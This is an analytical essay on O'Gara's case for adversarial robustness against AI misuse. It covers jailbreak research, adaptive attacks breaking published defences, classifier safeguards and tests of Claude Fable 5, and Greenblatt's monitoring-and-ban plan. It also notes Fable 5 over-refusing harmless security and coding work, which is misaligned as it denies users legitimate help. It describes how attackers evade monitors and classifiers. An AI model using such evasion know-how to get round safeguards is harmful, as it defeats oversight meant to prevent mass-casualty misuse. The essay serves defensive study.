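# Aidan O'Gara's argument that adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophic AI misuse

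## What O'Gara argued in 2023

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model keeps behaving as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. On 11 December 2023, the researcher Aidan O'Gara published a short essay, *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the informal debate about AI safety, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical research. O'Gara argued that work on robustness could lower the risk of catastrophic misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example through a biological weapon or large-scale cyberattacks. O'Gara wanted more researchers and money for making models that keep refusing harmful requests under attack.

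O'Gara, who posted as aogara, was then writing the AI Safety Newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, with Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. An undated Effective Altruism Forum bio under the same username describes him as a research engineering intern at the Center. He has since moved to Longview Philanthropy, where he leads grantmaking on US AI policy, according to Longview's *Aidan O’Gara* page.

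### Refusals, jailbreaks and access

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, including any dangerous knowledge the text contains. Its developer then trains it to act as an assistant, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model on the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). If raters consistently prefer a refusal over instructions for a weapon, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

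This training mostly changes what a model tends to do, more than what it knows, so a model that refuses to give dangerous information may still have it. The model also learns to refuse from examples, and may not refuse when an input is unlike them. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks or collect other people's and train the model to refuse those too. Nearly all leading models now go through it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a developer needs a specific example of a failure before training against it, so attackers can exploit failures that developers haven't yet found.

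O'Gara's argument concerns models behind an API (an interface for sending queries to a model), because robustness to cleverly written prompts is of little use against someone who can train the refusals away. Anthropic, for instance, keeps the weights of its Claude models (the numbers that determine how a model responds) on servers it controls, and customers send queries through an API. The company can therefore screen queries and answers, keep logs, close accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 4 and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall it.

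### A second reason to want robust models

Discussion of robustness on these forums had mostly been about scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems on work too complex for people to check unaided. In March 2023, the research nonprofit FAR.AI described how this could fail in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose a developer trains a main system using a helper system that scores its output. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well. If some bad outputs get high scores by mistake, training will tend to find them, and the main system will score well without being good. FAR.AI judged this risk high for both reinforcement learning from human feedback and scalable oversight. It judged the risk low to medium for plain imitation of human demonstrations, because that kind of training does little to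 reward outputs that fool a helper.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed this in forum comments. He argued that people keep rating fresh output during training, so they see each new trick and correct for it. On that view, a developer with a fragile helper mainly needs some extra human ratings. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI answered that the developer might need exponentially more ratings, and that the correction fails on tasks people cannot judge, which are the tasks scalable oversight is supposed to help with.

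O'Gara's argument does not depend on who was right about that. He first acknowledged the oversight discussions, then considered a different attacker. In the oversight case, an AI system in training can exploit weaknesses in the helper. In misuse, a person with an account exploits weaknesses in the main model, the one that customers talk to. FAR.AI had largely set those weaknesses aside, arguing that a well-intentioned but exploitable main system "would not necessarily pose a danger". Its essay did consider nation states attacking a highly capable system, but only in a scenario where nobody ever solves robustness.

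Earlier papers had partly linked robustness to misuse. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), warned that people might use machine learning for cyberattacks or research on novel weapons, and called for detectors that catch such use with few false alarms. In June 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and others at the Center for AI Safety, recommended misuse detection that holds up against evasion, along with identity screening, legal liability for developers and better biosecurity. These proposals concerned systems that monitor for misuse. O'Gara applied the same concern to the chat model's own refusals, and addressed readers who had treated robustness as part of oversight.

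### The four premises

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Misuse of AI could lead to catastrophe.
2. Current models do not reliably refuse to cause harm.
3. Researchers will probably not solve adversarial robustness easily.
4. Progress on it is nonetheless possible.

O'Gara listed cyberattacks, mass manipulation and weapons of mass destruction as dangers, and found biological terrorism the most compelling case. He conceded that the models of 2023 lacked key information, and that it was not clear they helped a would-be terrorist more than a textbook or a search engine did. His argument depended on a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told the US Congress that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the steps that a non-expert could not find elsewhere. If useful research takes years, waiting for proof of danger means starting too late, so the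 forecast is a reason to start early.

The claim about refusals was the easiest to support. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama had all gone through safety training. The simplest jailbreaks no longer worked well against the best of them, but researchers still got harmful answers with stronger jailbreaks. In August 2026, results varied more between systems. FAR.AI, which by then was testing company safeguards against misuse, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some systems resisted every family of jailbreak it tried, while others had numerous weaknesses.

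O'Gara cited the field's history as evidence that adversarial robustness is hard to achieve. Researchers had published thousands of papers on it over a decade, mostly about models other than chatbots, and most of the defences they proposed had failed under serious attack. He saw no reason to think that language models would be an exception.

O'Gara gave several reasons to expect progress. Adversarial training and adding altered examples to the training data had both brought real but partial gains. Some methods could guarantee a minimum level of performance, as long as the attacker could change the input only slightly. Language models had received much less attention than image classifiers, which left room for improvement. He thought better testing would also help, because many researchers had declared a defence sound after trying only weak attacks on it, and others had then built on the result.

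O'Gara concluded from these four steps that researchers and companies should put more effort into robustness, that donors should give it more funding, and that it belonged in the portfolio of technical AI safety research.

### Can the problem be hard and still worth funding?

O'Gara's claims that robustness is hard and that progress is possible are in tension. If ten years of work produced mostly broken defences, funding another few years looks like a poor use of a donor's money. But O'Gara's case for funding also depends on the problem being hard, because companies would fix an easy problem in the ordinary course of business, without donors' help.

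O'Gara responds that earlier research assumed overly narrow threat models, a threat model being a description of what the attacker wants and can do. He cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues make this criticism. Much of the field had studied attackers who may alter an image only by a tiny, mathematically bounded amount and who succeed if the classifier then mislabels it. But someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to care whether the file closely resembles a harmless program. Many published attacks also assumed full access to the network's internals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that where outsiders can only send queries, a practical defence against attackers with few or no queries might be possible.

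Only one of these two corrections helps the defender. Allowing the attacker to make more than small changes makes defence harder than the problem researchers had already been failing to solve. Defence becomes easier when the attacker cannot see the model's internals, and when the company can watch for suspicious activity, block accounts and adapt its defences. O'Gara based his hopes mainly on these advantages. He added that text might be easier to defend than images, since it comes in discrete units that an attacker cannot adjust by tiny degrees. He presented all of this as possibility, which gives researchers a reason to look for gains in a neglected version of the problem but does not show that the gains exist.

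O'Gara's other answer, probably the stronger one, was that a defence can be worth having even if it does not stop everybody. Most people cannot devise a new attack, and many could do no more than write a prompt by hand. Somebody with unlimited skill and money could train a dangerous model from scratch and would not need to jailbreak anyone else's. The attackers who matter are in between, and making jailbreaks slower and more expensive may deter some of them. This mostly resolves the tension, because defences can make attacks harder even if a complete solution is out of reach. The benefit depends on how easily skill spreads, though. One capable person can publish a working jailbreak for everyone else to use, and O'Gara himself noted that developers had blocked particular published attacks without disabling the technique that produced them.

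Nine months earlier, FAR.AI had drawn a different conclusion from much the same record. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates robustness as an area with plenty of researchers and only low to medium prospects of progress, and gives a 20 percent chance that anyone solves it before AI transforms the world. FAR.AI preferred to develop training methods that work even when the models involved are exploitable. It was thinking about oversight, but the idea also applies to misuse. Developers could accept that people will sometimes jailbreak the model, and build the surrounding system so that those who do can do little harm. Greenblatt proposed roughly this in reply to O'Gara.

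### What else the conclusion needs

O'Gara stated two assumptions. The first is that closed models, whose weights stay with the company, will have more dangerous capabilities than open-weight ones. If an open model is just as capable, a determined person can use it instead and avoid the closed model's refusals. The second is that malicious people will be able to query closed models at all. If companies became so secretive that outsiders lost access to the most powerful systems, robustness to outsiders' prompts would protect against very little. O'Gara expected both assumptions to hold "over the next few years", a short time for a research programme he expected to be slow.

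O'Gara's argument also relies on a third assumption, which he did not state, and the disagreement with Greenblatt depends on it. All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false if other defences were enough without any improvement in robustness. O'Gara supported several of these defences. He thought that removing hazardous information from training data should be standard practice, and he favoured methods for making a trained model forget such information, stronger legal incentives for companies, and better defences in society at large. He called robustness a complement to these. For that to justify new spending, the other defences must leave a gap that robustness would fill at a reasonable cost compared with strengthening one of them.

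O'Gara argues for the gap only when discussing monitoring. If a company uses a second AI system to catch dangerous queries, an attacker can try to fool that system too, so the monitor must itself be robust. This is a good reply to anyone who proposes automated monitoring as a substitute for robustness. But it doesn't establish how robust the monitor has to be, and Greenblatt, who agreed with almost every claim in the essay, thought the level of robustness in late 2023 would probably be enough.

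O'Gara's impression in 2023 was that companies were content to sell models that people could provoke into misbehaving, which would leave room for outside funding. Still, a donor might reasonably leave the work to the companies, since they have commercial reasons to prevent a disaster that people would trace back to their product. In the comments, O'Gara added that because companies need to solve the problem, perhaps external researchers should work on it too. That inference is shaky, because a company's need for a solution can just as well be a reason for outsiders to work on something that no company will fund.

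These gaps matter less because O'Gara's claim was modest. When Greenblatt doubted that misuse through an API was the best cause for many people to take up, O'Gara replied that he had deliberately avoided saying it was. He wanted robustness to count as useful safety research and to have a place in the field's courses and research agendas, but he did not think it should make up more than 5 or 10 percent of what safety-focused researchers were then producing. Part of his reasoning was that he expected the field to grow to 10,000 people later in the decade, and he doubted that its favourite topics, scalable oversight and the study of models' internal workings, could absorb them all. Five to 10 percent of a field that size would be 500 to 1,000 people. He also hoped that a few papers from safety-minded authors would draw other machine learning researchers to the problem and turn those already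 working on robustness towards more useful versions of it.

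## Can models be made to refuse reliably?

By late 2026, developers could make a model far harder to jailbreak than any on sale in 2023, but none had made one that was jailbreak-proof. Much of the improvement came from separate classifiers that companies placed around the model rather than from the model's own refusals. O'Gara claimed that refusals were unreliable, that the problem was hard and that progress was possible. All three claims have held up fairly well, though progress has been very uneven.

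### What the 2023 attacks measured

O'Gara's evidence that models did not reliably refuse came mainly from two papers. Zou and colleagues (2023) developed an attack on an open-weight model and then tried it on others. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a harmful answer on 46.9 percent of attempts and Anthropic's Claude 2 on 2.1 percent. Shah and colleagues (2023) used a different attack, and Claude 2 did worse than GPT-4, giving harmful answers 61.0 percent of the time compared with 42.5 percent. Without that attack, GPT-4 had complied with 0.23 percent of requests.

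The two teams used different requests and graded the answers differently, so comparing 46.9 percent with 42.5 percent makes little sense. But within each paper both models faced the same attack, and the ranking reversed from one paper to the other. A success rate therefore depends on the attack as much as on the model. Claude 2's 2.1 percent was evidence that one attack transferred poorly to it, and an attacker can use another. For misuse, the relevant number is closer to the highest success rate anyone has obtained, and even that may understate the risk, because someone may have a better, unpublished attack.

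The attackers didn't need to be researchers, either. Undergraduates in a class Kevin Esvelt taught at MIT needed only an hour to jailbreak chatbots past their refusals on questions about pandemics.

Two years later, refusals were still unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Its testers had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

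### Why published defences kept failing

O'Gara relied mostly on research about image classifiers to show that the problem was hard. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, had estimated that 90 percent of published defences were roughly useless. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for spotting manipulated inputs and defeated them all. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen other defences published at the main machine learning conferences.

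These defences failed because they were not tested well enough against attacks designed to defeat them. Suppose a researcher adds a defence to a model, reruns an attack that used to work, and publishes because the success rate falls sharply. That attack was designed before the defence existed. A real attacker will study how the defence responds and look for inputs that defeat both it and the model. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and without one the experiment gives almost no evidence about how the defence will do in use. The developers of the thirteen defences from 2020 had tried to test against adaptive attacks, but had not tried hard enough.

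O'Gara saw the same pattern starting with language models. Helbling and colleagues (2023) stopped Zou and colleagues' attack by having the model review its own answers and filter out harmful ones, but they did not test attacks aimed at the review step. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later used adaptive attacks to break twelve recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

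Defences that did survive serious testing brought modest gains. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark in which a program sorts small pictures into ten categories, the most robust classifiers of 2023 still failed on three of every ten pictures when an attacker could make only limited changes. Combining weak defences did not help much either. When He and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations, two of them designed so that the parts would work together, an adaptive attacker beat all three with small changes to the images. That result should worry a company planning to rely on several imperfect layers, though those experiments gave the attacker advantages that an AI company's customer lacks, such as unlimited, unmonitored attempts.

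The most relevant of O'Gara's examples came from Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation. Redwood tried to build a system that would continue a story without ever describing an injury. The team trained a classifier to screen the continuations, had people search for passages that fooled it, and trained it further on what they found. After Redwood published the work, one of its researchers took about 40 minutes to come up with a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and to which the classifier gave only a 0.10 percent probability of describing an injury.

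Redwood's researcher had written the continuation as well as the prompt, which is easier than getting a model to produce such a passage. The team also thought poor choices in training might explain the result, so it did not claim to have shown that the method cannot work. Still, the task was narrow and the team was motivated, and adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate even on randomly sampled passages.

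There is little evidence that models become robust on their own as they become more capable and understand requests better. Programs that play Go better than any human lose to much smaller programs that researchers train to beat them. The UK AI Security Institute compared language models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language that a weaker monitor does not. The institute concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money its developer puts into them, which fits O'Gara's view that more work on robustness would improve it.

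### Classifiers around the model

The best-known example of such work is the system that Anthropic's researchers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what kinds of content the system should allow or block. A language model used the rules to generate many example requests and answers, both harmless and harmful, including some disguised as they might be in a jailbreak. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the examples, one that reads what the user sends and another that reads the model's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data without retraining the main model.

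Anthropic invited outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try an early version of its classifiers. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result doesn't show that a system customers could use would hold up as well. The researchers then built a more permissive version and tested it automatically against thousands of generated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the system by 23.7 percent.

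The 4.4 percent figure comes from a test against a fixed set of attacks, and the history of image classifiers gives good reason to distrust such results. Anthropic ran a better test in February 2025, when it opened a demonstration to the public and offered prizes. One participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that uses less compute. It evaluates a question and its answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A first check that takes little compute screens all traffic, partly by using the main model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. The system refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Its outside testers included FAR.AI, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for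 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Neither system makes the main model itself refuse more reliably, so this work differs somewhat from what O'Gara described. But he had argued that a monitor must withstand attack, and these researchers worked on that problem by training classifiers against disguised requests and paying people to try to break them. The work counts as progress on adversarial robustness, though it is weaker support for his appeal to donors, since a company did it to protect its own products.

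### How much harder, and where

The UK AI Security Institute has published the clearest outside measure of improvement. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness took 10 minutes to get the earlier system to comply with 98 percent of requests related to biological misuse. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack, which got it to comply with 89 percent.

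Seven hours of work is also hardly an obstacle for a well-funded group with a skilled attacker. It is a bigger obstacle for a novice, who the institute expected would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The 40-fold figure compares only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is not a rate of improvement for the industry. The testers measured whether the systems complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

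Experts needed 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in one recent system, and more than ten times as long in a recent system from another developer. Within a single model, finding a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. Developers often build extra monitors for one danger and rely on the model's own training for the others. Some dangers are also easier to separate from legitimate use. The separation is particularly hard in cybersecurity, because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both start by asking where it is.

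In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model may become a less useful measure of its robustness.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with its heaviest safeguards to date. Anthropic gave a small group of approved organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

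SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reported good test results for Fable 5. Anthropic's automated attacks, on mostly simple tasks, succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular task. The UK institute's testers had more success. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and after about two days they had extended it to actions over several steps. They did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other systems by how long the testers took.

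Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies had called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

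In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that one would probably be found eventually and that perfect resistance did not seem possible for any developer. It aimed to make only narrow jailbreaks easy to develop, and to use monitoring to catch those that worked. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a widely used model, and that such a standard would stop every leading developer from releasing anything.

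Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explained the distinction more fully. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer one of these probably harmless requests, which is unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one particular dangerous thing, while a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic proposed that the industry judge a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily people could find it, and how easily they could turn it into an attack.

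Amazon's finding was minor by those criteria. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask.

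The dispute was about more than the jailbreak, so the episode doesn't clearly show how governments will treat jailbreaks. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) linked the order to suspicions that a group with ties to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Officials were also angry at the company. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had at first refused to treat the bypass as a real problem. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

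The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear what changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on foreign nationals' access.

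The 99 percent figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier will block the next one. A patch like this makes a model harder to break but cannot make it unbreakable. If governments insist on an unbreakable model, the only sure way to comply is to withhold the model or block so much that it is of little use. O'Gara's argument requires only that models can be made harder to break. Fable 5 supports that claim, since thousands of hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak and the UK institute's testers could not complete a full attack in the time they had.

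Security researchers had complained from the start that Fable 5 refused innocuous requests, and the new classifier made this worse by flagging more harmless coding and debugging work. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a 60 percent reduction in false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to help users find software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Under that rule, Amazon's researchers would probably not have needed a jailbreak to get most of what they extracted from Fable 5 in June.

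## Could monitoring and bans do the job instead?

Ryan Greenblatt thought a company could manage catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2 if it checked who its customers were, monitored their requests, and banned the dangerous ones before they learned enough to do harm. He argued this first in a comment and then in a longer post in January 2024, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He wasn't sure companies would take these measures by default, but they seemed considerably easier to him than making models very robust.

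### Greenblatt's plan

Greenblatt imagined a small team of non-experts who want to build a biological weapon and keep getting stuck. A model would have to give them the equivalent of many hours of advice, which he estimated would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. Each query gives the company another chance to catch them.

The company first removes biology data, especially virology, from the main model's training data and checks that the model is weak at biology. Customers who need biology use a second model, trained on the removed data and served separately. To use it, they must pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check by proving their identity, for example with a passport. This makes it hard to open another account and gives the police someone to prosecute. The second model might cost five times as much, partly to pay for the supervision.

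Several automated monitors then check the queries and answers. Greenblatt wanted the monitors to differ so that a single trick would be unlikely to fool them all. Some would see only the question or only the answer, and others a paraphrase. Showing a monitor less makes it less accurate but harder to manipulate. Human experts review perhaps the most suspicious 1 percent of queries. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the customer and tells the FBI. It also permanently bans customers who attempt a jailbreak.

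Monitoring and bans depend heavily on keeping attackers from practising. Under Greenblatt's plan, attackers would learn that they had failed only when they were banned. He proposed testing the plan with red teams of biology and language-model experts who know its design in outline and can practise on a copy they build themselves. The plan passes if a red team trying to get through about 50 varied dangerous queries would very probably be caught.

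Cybercrime needs a different version, because Greenblatt doubted that a company could keep its main model from being capable of it. He expected AI to increase cybercrime mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper, so a few hundred queries would do little damage. For illustration, he suggested that a company might keep damages below $100 million by keeping criminals below 100,000 queries. At that rate of $1,000 per query, monitors could miss far more than in biology. People would review perhaps 0.01 percent of queries. Identity checks (KYC) might be impractical on the main service, and without them banned users could return. The company would therefore estimate the total damage and start requiring identification if it grew too large.

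### Why a weak monitor might be enough

Suppose the company can afford to have experts review one biology query in a thousand. Nearly all queries are harmless, so this amounts to a false positive rate (the share of harmless queries wrongly flagged) of 0.1 percent. Suppose also that a skilled attacker has a 95 percent chance of getting each dangerous query past the monitors, which makes the detection rate (the share of dangerous queries flagged) only 5 percent. If the attacker needs 100 queries, the chance that all of them get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The company therefore has about a 99.4 percent chance of catching the attacker.

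The same formula gives very different answers for other inputs. The table shows the chance of catching an attacker who needs a given number of dangerous queries:

| Queries needed | 1% detection rate | 5% detection rate | 40% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 78.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If a monitor catches 5 percent of harmful queries, an attacker who needs 10 queries instead of 100 will probably escape. The company would have to catch about 40 percent to have the same chance of detecting the attacker as it had over 100 queries. Greenblatt considered a scenario in which between 1 and 30 queries would be dangerous, because the model occasionally gives a very good idea or points to the ideal source. He thought this probably wouldn't help a terrorist much, but he isn't a biosecurity expert and acknowledged that it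 might be a crux.

The number of attackers matters too. If 200 people independently try, each with a 0.6 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70 percent. Escaping here means getting the answers, which is still some way from having a weapon. Greenblatt's solution was that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts that used the company's models, the company must shut down the biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable. This works well when attackers arrive one at a time, because the chance that any of the first four escapes is only about 2 percent. It works less well if many start at once. The rule also counts only the people whom the monitors catch, so if the monitors are failing badly, few investigations open and the company sees no reason to act.

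The formula assumes that each query has an independent 5 percent chance of detection. But a 5 percent average could also mean that the monitors flag every query from one attacker in twenty and none from the other nineteen, who have found a bypass that always works. In that case, the chance of catching an attacker is 5 percent, however many queries they send. Real monitors will fall between these extremes, and the average detection rate alone isn't enough to tell where.

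Greenblatt recognised that the plan would fail if a user could jailbreak the model while consistently getting past the monitors. He hoped that varied monitors and the threat of a ban would make that very hard. His plan therefore still needed some robustness, because the monitors as a group had to prevent someone with few chances to practise on them from reliably getting past. That is a much weaker requirement than a model that always refuses.

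### O'Gara's reply

O'Gara liked the plan, particularly the know-your-customer checks, the human review and the separate biology model. But he pointed out that the plan still relied on automated monitors, and would be more expensive or less effective if they were fragile. Avoiding this problem entirely would require people to read everything, so he worked out what that would cost.

A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month. If a subscriber sends 10 queries a day and a person spends 15 seconds reading each, the reading takes 75 minutes a month. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, nearly the whole subscription. For a larger service, O'Gara used Google Search, which handles roughly 3 trillion searches a year. At one cent each, reading them all would cost about $30 billion, or two-thirds of the profit he estimated for Search. The $30 billion estimate assumes that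 a person reads 500 searches an hour, about twice as fast as in the ChatGPT example. At 15 seconds each, the cost would be over $60 billion, more than his estimate of Search's entire profit.

These figures rule out reading everything for most companies, but Greenblatt had proposed reading between 0.01 and 1 percent. O'Gara objected that attacks often beat detection systems in 50 or even 100 percent of attempts, so unreliable monitors would not save much money without missing more misuse. Greenblatt responded with the 99.4 percent calculation. Even a monitor that misses 95 percent of dangerous queries may be good enough when the attacker has to beat it a hundred times. Greenblatt also suspected that the attackers behind O'Gara's figures had been able to practise. O'Gara confirmed this for the paper he had cited, and said others had done about as well against models such as Claude that used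 several defences.

O'Gara then restated the requirement as a monitor with "5% precision" and a 0.1 percent false positive rate. He correctly described the 5 percent as the share of dangerous queries that the monitor identifies, but the term for that is detection rate, not precision. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are dangerous, and it can be very low even when the detection rate is good.

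A research project that O'Gara suggested in the same thread shows how far apart the two can be. Researchers would simulate a company looking for 100 malicious queries among a trillion, with a budget for human review. With Greenblatt's numbers, the monitors would flag about five of the malicious queries and a billion harmless ones, a precision of one in 200 million. To reach 5 percent precision while still catching five, they could raise only 95 false alarms in the trillion queries.

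Reading a billion alarms at O'Gara's lowest wage and 15 seconds each would cost about $21 million, which is not much for a service with a trillion queries. A harder problem is that a reviewer who has seen millions of harmless queries might not recognise the dangerous one. O'Gara's simulation leaves this out, because paying for a review reveals the true answer. Greenblatt's separate biology service would help a great deal. If the same 100 queries were among 10 million biology queries, the monitors would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and one flagged query in 2,000 would be dangerous.

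By the end, the two mostly agreed. Both thought more robust monitors would help considerably, and O'Gara thought a model like Claude 2 could probably already meet Greenblatt's requirement. He worried that this might not last, since new attacks kept appearing and models that accept images are harder to defend. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the text of the answer. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested these defences, and Greenblatt said a realistic red team could prove him wrong.

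### What companies built

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted many parts of this approach. An Anthropic risk report from early 2026 says the company's defences against chemical and biological misuse include live classifiers, later monitoring of stored traffic, access controls, payments for reported weaknesses, an investigations team and rapid response. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who follow up automated alerts and outside tips, try to identify who is responsible, and ban the accounts.

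Identity checks have spread fastest in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and in May the company began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Individual members must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they must also sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device, or they revert to ordinary access. Anthropic has a similar programme for security teams and, with the US government, has started one for life scientists. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Anthropic's most capable model for both fields as available only to vetted organisations.

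The biggest difference from Greenblatt's plan is that Anthropic left the dangerous knowledge in its public model. Mythos 5.1, like Mythos 5, is the public Fable model with fewer safeguards. Someone who fully jailbroke Fable 5.1 would therefore get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved scientists, whereas the public model in Greenblatt's plan would know little biology even if jailbroken. This makes Anthropic's public release depend heavily on robust classifiers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about its programme for giving selected organisations early access, Anthropic had called for "highly robust safeguards" before a general release and said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had them.

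Anthropic also gives attackers more feedback than Greenblatt wanted. Users can see when a weaker model has answered their biology query instead of Fable 5. Greenblatt had listed this kind of switch as an optional extra and warned that it lets people learn from their failures, though a company can watch for this and ban them.

He had also expected privacy to get in the way of human review, and thought companies should tell customers that queries to powerful models aren't private. Anthropic started close to that position. Upstox reported in June 2026 that business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety purposes. After customers complained, Anthropic announced a system for Fable 5.1 in which businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Automated detection continues, but Greenblatt's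 plan assumed that the AI company's own staff would do the human review. A customer that reviews its own staff may notice a rogue employee, but it has little reason to report misuse that it is responsible for.

### What Anthropic's investigators found

The best public evidence on how monitoring and bans work in practice is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm, since the same work could lead to treatments or weapons. The report includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish.

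In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more dangerous. It blocked every exchange linked to the request, so the live defence worked. But only a later investigation revealed that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and a service that kept no data. Its developer bought access from resellers and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

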